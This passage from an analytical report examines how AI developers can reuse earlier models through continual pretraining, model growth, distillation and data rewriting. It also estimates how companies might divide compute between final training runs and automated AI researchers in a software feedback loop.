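L is the model's prediction error after both stages of training, D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, and D₂ is the number in the second. The other letters are positive constants. A longer first stage gives the second stage a better starting point, but it also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each additional token in the second stage helps less.

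Liew and Kato give 10¹⁷ first-stage tokens as an example of where the exponent might reach zero. If so, the exponent would be about 43% smaller after a first stage of 10 trillion tokens than after one of 10 billion. This extrapolates far beyond their experiments, in which the largest base model had 1 billion parameters, and they expect the formula to break down well before the exponent reaches zero.

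### Making the old model larger

A successor often needs more parameters than its predecessor, and developers can add them without discarding the old ones. Modern methods for this go back to Net2Net, which Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens published in 2015. To widen a layer, Net2Net copies some of its units and divides their outgoing weights among the copies, so the next layer receives the same total as before. To deepen a network, it inserts layers that initially pass their input on unchanged. The larger network starts out giving the same answers as the smaller one, and further training puts the new parameters to use.

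Enlarging an existing model can speed up training even if it changes the model's answers at first. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested eight ways of growing a language model from 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The best method was to stack copies of the whole network on top of one another. This initially changed the model's answers, but training was about 1.5 times as fast as starting from scratch. None of the four widening methods was faster than starting from scratch.

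In a test, a stacked model with 7 billion parameters needed 194 billion tokens to reach the level that ordinary training reached with 300 billion, a saving of 35%. The saving may shrink in very long runs. For a model with 410 million parameters, it fell from 35% at 400 billion tokens to 24% at 700 billion.

These savings already account for the compute used to train the small model, which Du and colleagues trained on only 10 billion tokens before stacking it. Because the small model wasn't a finished predecessor, their method is closer to a better way of organizing a single training run than to reusing last year's model.

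*Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) takes this approach further. Training starts with a model that has no layers or one layer between its input and output, and the rest are added after about 80% of the steps. The early steps take very little computation, so the whole run needs about a fifth as much. But the number of steps doesn't fall, and that also limits how short a run can be. The result is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that stacking copies of a one-layer model did worse than starting from scratch, although the two studies used different learning-rate schedules.

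In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many "experts", that had already finished most of their training. In a well-trained model, the parameters tend to get larger from the early layers to the late ones. Stacking breaks this pattern by putting an early layer directly after a late one. Wang and colleagues got better results than stacking by duplicating each layer in place, so layers 1, 2, 3 became 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3.

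In one experiment, researchers grew a model from 17 billion parameters to 35 billion and then to 70 billion, using 1 trillion tokens in total. The final model scored an average of 6.2 points higher than a model trained from scratch with the same additional computation. But this comparison leaves out the computation used to train the original 17-billion-parameter model.

| Starting model | Grown model | Result compared with training from scratch | Cost of starting model included? |
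|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on 10 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters | Same level with 35% fewer tokens | Yes |
| Model with no layers or one layer | Up to 7 billion parameters | About a fifth of the computation | Yes |
| Well-trained model with 17 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 6.2 points higher | No |
| Well-trained model with 3 billion parameters | 6 billion parameters | About the same or slightly better | Yes |

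The last two rows are consistent. A company that already has a good model can get some value from its past spending by reusing the model, but it wouldn't gain much by fully training a smaller model just to enlarge it.

Wang and colleagues' models ended up better when the starting model had trained for longer, but they also improved less. With the same additional computation, a model grown from an early checkpoint went from 35.7% to 42.1%, and one grown from a late checkpoint went from 46.4% to 49.0%. The head start outweighed the smaller improvement because the second stage was short, which explains the apparent contradiction with Liew and Kato. When Liew and Kato grew a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, a new model overtook it in a long enough run, even though they didn't count the computation used to train the old one.

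Upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. The developer copies part of each layer several times to make the experts and adds a router to choose among them. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that upcycling is more efficient than training from scratch when the additional training is short, but that starting from scratch is better beyond a certain number of tokens. They also found that the advantage of upcycling shrinks as the original model gets larger or is trained for longer.

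### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, is an unusually clear example of both reuse and retraining. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI kept training one model from June 2018 to April 2019 while the game was updated and the team gave the system new information and actions and enlarged its network. There was a major change about every two weeks, far too often to restart training from scratch each time.

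The team instead carried the old parameters over in more than 20 operations it called "surgery". When it added a new input, it set the connections from that input to zero, so the input had no effect at first. Training then strengthened the connections if they proved useful. When the team added units to a layer, it set their incoming connections to random values and their outgoing connections to zero.

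This didn't work for the network's largest component, a layer that feeds its own output back into itself. Random connections would have disturbed its behaviour, and connections set to zero would have kept all the new units identical. When the team doubled the layer's size in August 2018, it used random values small enough to cause no noticeable loss of skill. This let the team grow the model from 44 million parameters to 157 million without restarting training.

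Surgery let the team switch to a new version of the game eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. Afterwards, the team trained a new model called Rerun from scratch, using the final versions of the game, network and training code.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Training compute, in PFLOP/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the championship match, 820 ± 50 by the end | 150 ± 5 |
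| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

(One PFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One passage in the paper says Rerun ended on 12 June, but only the July date in its appendix fits the stated length of two months.)

Rerun used about 20% as much compute as OpenAI Five, the original Dota 2 model, and became the stronger player. The compute comparison covers only the chips that updated the model, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the remaining cost came from playing the practice games.

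The team couldn't have trained Rerun in 2018, because finding the right design and settings took ten months of experiments. Surgery made those experiments possible. Berner and colleagues estimate that 20 restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months. Reuse also meant that the team always had a skilled player on which to test its next idea.

The case for training from scratch is that the old model stopped improving at a lower level than the new one reached. With only one run of each kind, it's hard to tell how much of this was due to surgery. OpenAI Five had also trained on outdated versions of the game and gone through many experiments with its settings. But a model that a developer keeps reusing would probably have a similar history.

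A company in a software feedback loop could keep updating one model through frequent changes, then train a new one from scratch once enough improvements had built up to justify it. Language models may be harder to update this way than OpenAI Five, which had less to forget because it produced its own training data by playing against itself and its goal of winning never changed.

### Training a new model on the old one's predictions

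In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the predictions of an existing one (the teacher). The student doesn't need the teacher's parameters, so the two can have very different designs.

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the token that actually came next. If a sentence reads "She poured herself a cup of coffee", any probability the model put on "tea" counts as a mistake. A good teacher might give "coffee" 50% and "tea" 40%, and the student can learn from one sentence that both are sensible. Leaving out a technical term for stability, the training objective is to minimize

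**(1 − λ) × [−log q(x)] + λ × [−Σ p(a) log q(a)]**

Here x is the actual next token, q is the student's probability for a token, p is the teacher's, and the sum covers every possible token a. This is ordinary pretraining when λ is 0, and the student learns only from the teacher when λ is 1.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested pure imitation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They could predict a student's error, usually to within about 1%, from its size, the number of tokens it trained on, and the teacher's own error. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on the teacher's error.

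The cost has three parts:

**FLOP ≈ 3·F_S·D_S + F_T·D_S + 3·F_T·D_T**

F_S and F_T are the FLOP that the student and the teacher need to process one token, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for the teacher's predictions, and the third is for training the teacher. Training takes three times as much compute per token as prediction because training also requires calculating how to adjust the model's parameters.

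If the company already has the teacher, the third term disappears. A teacher of the same size as the student still adds a third to the computation for each training token, so distillation saves computation only if the student needs at least 25% fewer tokens. With a teacher half that size, the threshold falls to 14%. The company can reduce the added computation by storing the teacher's predictions and using them for several students.

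Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation from an existing teacher beats ordinary pretraining up to a certain amount of compute, after which ordinary pretraining catches up. If the company has to train a teacher for just one student, it does better to train the student directly.

In a feedback loop, the previous model already exists and can serve as the teacher. The compute threshold above which distillation stops helping rises with the student's size, which is encouraging for large models. But frontier companies train on a great deal of data, and the experiments used at most 512 billion tokens, so they don't show whether a frontier run would fall above or below that threshold.

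### Cheaper copies and stronger models

Developers often use distillation to make a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one. The small model takes less compute to run, which is useful in a feedback loop, but it usually isn't better than the large one. Pruning, which removes parts of a large model and retrains what remains, is used for the same purpose. Even then, reuse doesn't always help. *Small LLMs* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that training the smaller design from scratch can work as well as pruning a larger model and fine-tuning it.

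A weak teacher can help train a stronger student, although imitating the teacher could also hold the student back. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that teachers with fewer parameters or less training than their students could improve those students during language-model pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues also observed students that outperformed their teachers.

A better teacher can make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a gap in learning ability, which makes a very capable teacher's predictions too hard for the student to imitate. This should be less of a problem in a feedback loop, where the student is meant to be more capable than the teacher.

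*Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) proposes a training schedule for image models. The student imitates a teacher that is up to 15% weaker than the student would normally become until it catches up, then trains without it. The developer has to compute the teacher's predictions only early in the run, and the teacher can't limit the student later. But this can speed up only the part of training in which the student is still worse than the teacher, and that part may be short if the student ends up much stronger.

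### Preparing the training data

An old model can also select, rewrite or write the text that a new model learns from. Selection takes the least compute. If a model with a hundredth as many parameters as the new one reads ten documents for every one it keeps, this adds only about 3% to the compute needed to train on the selected text, by the same arithmetic as for distillation. Selection is worthwhile if the new model would have learned little from the discarded documents.

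Rewriting takes more compute, because the old model has to read the original and then produce a new version. If the old model is as large as the new one and the two versions are equally long, rewriting adds about two-thirds to the compute needed to train on the result once. To break even, the new model would have to need at least 40% fewer tokens than it would with the original text. The required reduction is probably larger in practice, since generating text one token at a time often uses chips less efficiently than training does. A company can reduce the compute by rewriting with a smaller model, or spread it over several training runs by reusing the rewritten text.

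*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) tested this on code. Continuing a model's pretraining on ordinary code datasets improved its coding scores only slightly, but using 16.1 billion tokens of rewritten code helped more. Each experiment took about 25 hours on 64 H100 chips. Rewriting the code also took substantial chip time, but the developers had to do it only once.

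These results show better performance from the same amount of training, which is hard to convert into days saved on a frontier run. Byrnes roughly guesses that better data made it eight times cheaper to train a model to GPT-2's level, but his estimate covers every kind of improvement in data, including those made by people.

Poor synthetic data (text written by a model) can cancel the benefit. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of damage from one round of training on rephrased web text. But textbook-style material written by models often made the new model worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. Rephrasing may be safer because most of the information still comes from the original text.

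A feedback loop would involve many rounds. A model's writing tends to omit some of the rarest facts and expressions in its training data, so a successor trained on that writing sees them even less often. After several generations they can disappear, which is called model collapse. *RePro* (2025) cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which models deteriorated rapidly when each one learned from the previous one's output. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that synthetic data can also make a model lose skills and benefit less from larger training runs.

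*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by the same group, found that even 1% synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. The result comes from a simplified statistical model and looks too pessimistic for current practice, since developers already use synthetic data widely. Companies can also keep the original human text and check some of what their models write, for example by running code. But one successful round of rephrasing is weak evidence that ten rounds in a row would work.

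### How much of a frontier run reuse could save

Suppose the new model needs k times as much effective training compute as the old one. Methods that pass on what the old model already knows can then save at most 1/k of the new training run, because even if the old model's training counts in full towards the total, the company still has to supply k − 1 times the old model's effective compute.

| Successor's effective training compute, relative to its predecessor | Largest possible saving |
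|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 63% |
| 3 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 10% |
| 140 times | 0.7% |

The first row corresponds to roughly three months of progress in training efficiency at the recent pace. The last row is the estimated jump from GPT-4 to Grok 3. Reuse could therefore save most of a training run if a company made small, frequent improvements, but almost nothing if it waited for a very large one.

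Continual pretraining could come closest to this limit, provided the new methods work with the old model. It would probably save less after several updates, because Liew and Kato's results suggest that additional training has diminishing returns. Davidson's continuous-retraining spreadsheet omits this effect by adding new training fully to the old. Growing a finished model has the same limit and similar problems. For improvements of around 1.6 times, a saving of a quarter to a half seems plausible for the first few updates, but this is a guess, since none of the experiments approaches frontier scale.

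Distillation would probably save less. Generating the old model's predictions takes computation, and the predictions help most while the new model is still less capable than the old one. If the successor needs ten times as much training as its predecessor, even perfectly transferring everything the old model learned would shorten the run by only about a tenth.

Starting with a small new model and growing it during the run doesn't depend on the predecessor, so the 1/k limit doesn't apply. The 35% saving at 7 billion parameters might carry over to frontier models, but the run that showed it used less than one twenty-thousandth as much computation as Grok 3's. A company also gets this saving only once, because its later runs will already be using the method.

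Better data isn't subject to the limit either, since a model can find or write material from which its successor learns more than the model itself did. This could be the most valuable form of reuse in the long run, but it's also the hardest to quantify.

Even a large saving from reuse wouldn't remove Davidson's extra doubling. If reuse halved the length of every training run, each cycle would be faster, but halving the run again would still take another doubling of training efficiency. Reuse would affect the loop more if the saving grew over time, for example because companies made smaller improvements more often. The evidence on loss of plasticity suggests that companies would still need to train a model from scratch occasionally.

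### When the architecture changes

Continual pretraining and model growth work only if the new model can reuse the old parameters. Developers can add layers, widen them or turn them into experts, but there may be no useful way to carry parameters over to a design that does different calculations. OpenAI's surgeries had the same restriction. They enlarged the LSTM at the centre of OpenAI Five but never replaced it with another kind of network.

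A company that insisted on reusing its LSTM's parameters would have missed the large efficiency gain from switching to Transformers. If AI researchers discover something equally important, the first model to use it will probably have to start training from random parameters. The old model could still help prepare the training data. The new model could also be trained to match the old model's predictions, which is easiest if both divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise their predictions don't line up.

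## Dividing compute between training and automated researchers

Even without a better training method, a company can shorten a training run by giving it more chips. In a software feedback loop, those chips have to come from experiments, automated researchers or paying customers. Final training runs take only a small share of research compute today, so companies seem to have plenty of chips to move. But research slows when it loses chips, and the slowdown can cancel out all the time saved.

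### What companies spend on final runs

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only about a tenth of that went to the final runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu made similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

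*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the split directly for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Developer | R&D compute | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

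Experiments took up most of the compute at every stage of Olmo 3's development, including 68.5% for pretraining and more than 91% for each stage of post-training. In the team's earlier and simpler projects, experiments and failed runs had taken about half of the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, since each one needs its own round of experiments. Their figures leave out synthetic data, which the team generated on a different kind of chip. They estimate that generating it caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final runs together.

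The OpenAI figure is much rougher. Epoch AI estimated it from press reports on investor documents, which included projections for the last part of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, where the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the total research spending $2 billion.

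All three company estimates also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for a 10% share to actually be a majority.

OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly three times OpenAI's 2025 budget. That total doesn't show how much goes to final training runs.

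### What a larger share for training would buy

If a company raised training's share of its research compute from 10% to 50%, a training run could take as little as a fifth of the time. A 90-day run would take 18 days if the work divided well among the extra chips. The automated researchers would have 50% of the compute instead of 90%, a cut of 44%.

A fivefold gain is probably too optimistic for a company like OpenAI, because a large run can use far more than 10% of the chips while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates that OpenAI rented about 250,000 H100s on average in 2024. GPT-4.5 would have used 16% to 40% of them, so using all of them could have made the run only 2.5 to 6 times as fast. Dean also doubts that OpenAI could have used many more chips for one run, because its chips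 came from at least three providers and the data centres weren't well enough connected.

A simple model shows the cost to research. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from the published literature. Suppose that the next model needs W months of training and R months of research, if each could use all the chips. The company permanently assigns a share s of the chips to training and the rest to research, and it finishes the research before training starts. One cycle then takes

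**W/s + R/(1 − s)**

months. The cycle is shortest when

**s = √W / (√W + √R)**

The table uses a W of 1 and an R of 4, which is close to the ratio for Olmo 3.

| Share for training | Months of research | Months of training | Total for one model | Months between models if the two overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 10 | 14.4 | 10 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 33% | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

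The best share is one third, which gives a nine-month cycle. An equal split gives a ten-month cycle, so the company loses little time by missing the best share.

If the company researches the next model while it trains the current one, the best share falls to one fifth and a new model arrives every five months. But each idea still takes ten months to reach a working model, five for research and five for training, and longer if it just misses a training run.

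The 20% and 50% rows have the same total because the share that produces models most often always gives the same total wait as an equal split. For example, a company might spend 10% of its compute on a 90-day training run and the other 90% on 90 days of research for the next model. If it switches to an equal split, training takes 18 days and research takes 162, so an idea still needs 180 days in total.

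The company could do better by alternating all its chips between research and training. If it used every chip for research for four months and then for training for one, it would get a new model every five months, and each model would take only five months from the start of research to the end of training. However, the AI researchers would have to stop work during each month of training, and the training run would have to use all the chips efficiently.

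### When research slows less than its compute

The model so far assumes that halving research compute makes research take twice as long. That is too pessimistic if AI researchers often duplicate one another's work.

Davidson and Houlden use an exponent of 0.3 for research labour, so 30 times as many AI researchers would make software progress only 2.8 times as fast. Researchers who think 30 times faster would make progress 5.5 times as fast, because a single fast researcher doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. The formula also gives compute for experiments an exponent of 0.5. If a company cuts the compute for researchers and experiments in the same proportion, the speed of research falls in proportion to that compute raised to the power 0.8.

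They also cite a survey from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI researchers surveyed thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a power of only about 0.22.

If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power a, the cycle takes W/s + R/(1 − s)^a. The last column is for the same company as before, which needs 180 days per idea at a 10% share and then moves to an equal split.

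| Estimate of a | Best share for training | Shortest cycle | Days per idea after moving from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (research slows in proportion) | 33% | 9 months | 180 |
| 0.8 (Davidson and Houlden's formula) | 37% | 8.5 months | 162 |
| 0.22 (survey) | 60% | 6.6 months | 121 |

The value of moving chips into training depends heavily on how badly research needs them. If the survey's answers are right, an equal split would cut the wait by a third. But those answers are guesses about conditions the researchers hadn't worked under, and Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a cut of only 10%. If the company overlaps research with training and cares only about how often models arrive, the best share stays between 20% and 24% for all three values of a.

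The equal split of compute in Davidson's spreadsheets is therefore reasonable for a company that wants to get ideas into models quickly, even though companies now use a much smaller share for final training runs.

### How many AI researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers on how much text OpenAI's chips can produce, which they put at about 10¹³ tokens per day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat such a run as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10¹³ by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The range allows for each researcher needing ten times as many tokens, or a tenth as many.

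This calculation uses only the chips that run finished models. Most of these chips now serve customers. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on them, about a quarter of its total compute spending by Epoch's count. If the share is still similar, each 1% of OpenAI's compute could run about 750,000 AI researchers. A small share of the chips could therefore support a very large workforce, unless expert-level AI costs much more to run than today's models.

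Dean gets a similar number for the leading company in the AI 2027 scenario. In early 2027, the company uses 6% of its compute to run 300,000 copies of its AI, each producing 230 tokens per second. Together they would produce about 6 × 10¹² tokens per day, which equals the work of 12 million researchers at the number of tokens per researcher that Chan and colleagues use.

A company can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. In one of Dean's examples, 1,000 specialized chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The second option produces a fifteenth as many tokens, but by Davidson and Houlden's estimates, research would be only about 12% slower, because extra speed helps much more than extra copies. A setup between these two would probably work better than either. If speed matters this much, counting AI researchers by the tokens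 they produce can be misleading.

### How AI 2027 divides compute

Dean also estimates how the leading company in AI 2027 would divide its compute, basing the 2024 shares on OpenAI. He calls these estimates a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
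| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share of compute for AI researchers rises only to 6% because Dean thinks research labour will by then be abundant and compute for experiments will be scarce. Experiments therefore get nearly six times as much compute as the AI researchers that design them. Most of the additional chips were previously used for training runs and serving customers.

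Dean's 40% for training runs in 2024 is far higher than Epoch's 10%, mostly because they count different things as training. The press reports behind Epoch's estimate also put OpenAI's training compute at $3 billion, or 60% of its R&D total, and Dean's figures imply about the same share. But only about $500 million of the $3 billion went to the final runs of released models. Dean's 4% for experiments still looks too low, since Epoch's $2 billion for research compute is nearly 30% of the total.

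In Dean's forecast, pretraining falls from 60% of training compute in 2024 to 5% in late 2027, or 1% of the company's total compute. The company finishes its last large pretraining run in early 2027 and then improves the same model through post-training. AI 2027 therefore largely avoids the delay from retraining by assuming that one base model can support most of an intelligence explosion, which nobody has shown.

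The company's stock of chips also grows 60-fold in the scenario between 2024 and late 2027, so even the activities whose shares shrink get many more chips than before. With a fixed stock, raising the share for experiments from 4% to 35% would leave fewer chips for everything else.

### Whether cheaper inference frees chips for training

If a company halves the compute needed to run each AI researcher, it can keep the same number of researchers and move half of their chips into training. With Dean's compute shares for late 2027, this would raise training's share of all compute from 20% to 23% and make a training run about 13% shorter.

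The same improvement would save more compute if it also applied to serving customers, generating data and monitoring AI systems, which also consist mostly of running finished models. Together with the automated researchers, these uses take 45% of the compute in Dean's forecast for late 2027. Halving the compute they need would free enough chips to more than double the share for training.

More efficient inference also shortens reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, generating the attempts it learned from took 87% of the energy in the last two stages of post-training. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips updating the model were idle about three-quarters of the time while attempts finished.

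When each AI researcher needs less compute, a company may prefer to run more researchers instead of moving the freed chips to training. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, 1% more researchers adds about 0.3% to the speed of research, however many there already are. The best split of chips between researchers and training therefore stays the same, and the company should use all the freed compute to run more researchers. Moving chips to training makes sense only if the 0.3% gain shrinks as the number of researchers grows, for example because they have to wait for experiments.

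Companies don't seem to have reached that point. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimate that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. If this use took up 4% of OpenAI's compute, as in Dean's guess for 2026, and that share doubled just as quickly, it would take up all of the compute in less than five months. The growth has to slow soon or take chips from other work.

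Epoch AI also found that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of this gain probably came from newer chips with better memory, which wouldn't be available in a software feedback loop.

### Whether experiments are the scarcer input

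A company with millions of automated researchers could have far more ideas than it can test. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments and compute for running these researchers as separate inputs, because a shortage of either could hold back progress even if the company had plenty of the other.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have studied how easily research labour can replace experiments. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

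If testing an idea takes 1% as much compute as the final training run, a company that divided its compute in the same proportions as Olmo 3's developers could run about 460 tests per model, provided it used all the compute outside the final run for them. Having a million AI researchers would not increase the number of tests it could run.

Better training efficiency doesn't automatically raise that number. If efficiency doubles and the company uses the gain to train a better model, the final run and a test 1% as large each take as many FLOP as before. If the company instead halves the length of the run, each test also takes half as much compute, so the company can do twice as many per month and research speeds up too. But it still gets only 460 tests per model, which becomes a problem if good ideas get harder to find.

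The argument holds only if useful tests must grow with the final run, and it isn't clear that they must. Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones, but AI researchers might get better at drawing conclusions from them. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could look for methods that need less compute to develop, or make progress without experiments at all. But automated researchers would also produce many more ideas to check.

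Davidson and Houlden give another reason to doubt that a fixed number of chips would slow research much. If the most important experiments are close to the size of a frontier run, past growth in compute never let companies do more of them, because frontier runs grew as well. Software still improved quickly. They therefore lower their estimate of r, the returns to research effort, only from 4 to 3 to account for the lack of new chips for experiments. Their argument is plausible, but it also implies that past progress relied on experiments getting larger, which couldn't continue with a fixed number of chips.

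If experiments are the scarcest input and AI researchers need few chips, cutting research compute slows research roughly in proportion. In the first row of the earlier table, which covers this case, raising training's share of compute from 10% to 50% makes the run five times shorter but doesn't get ideas into models any sooner. If small experiments are informative enough, the company is closer to the last row and can shorten its runs while slowing research much less.

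Companies could provide some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of R&D spending among people, data, experiments and AI researchers as one of the biggest unknowns. Knowing those shares still wouldn't tell us how much research slows when researchers have less compute. A company could measure that by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute for a few months and comparing how much each team improves training efficiency.
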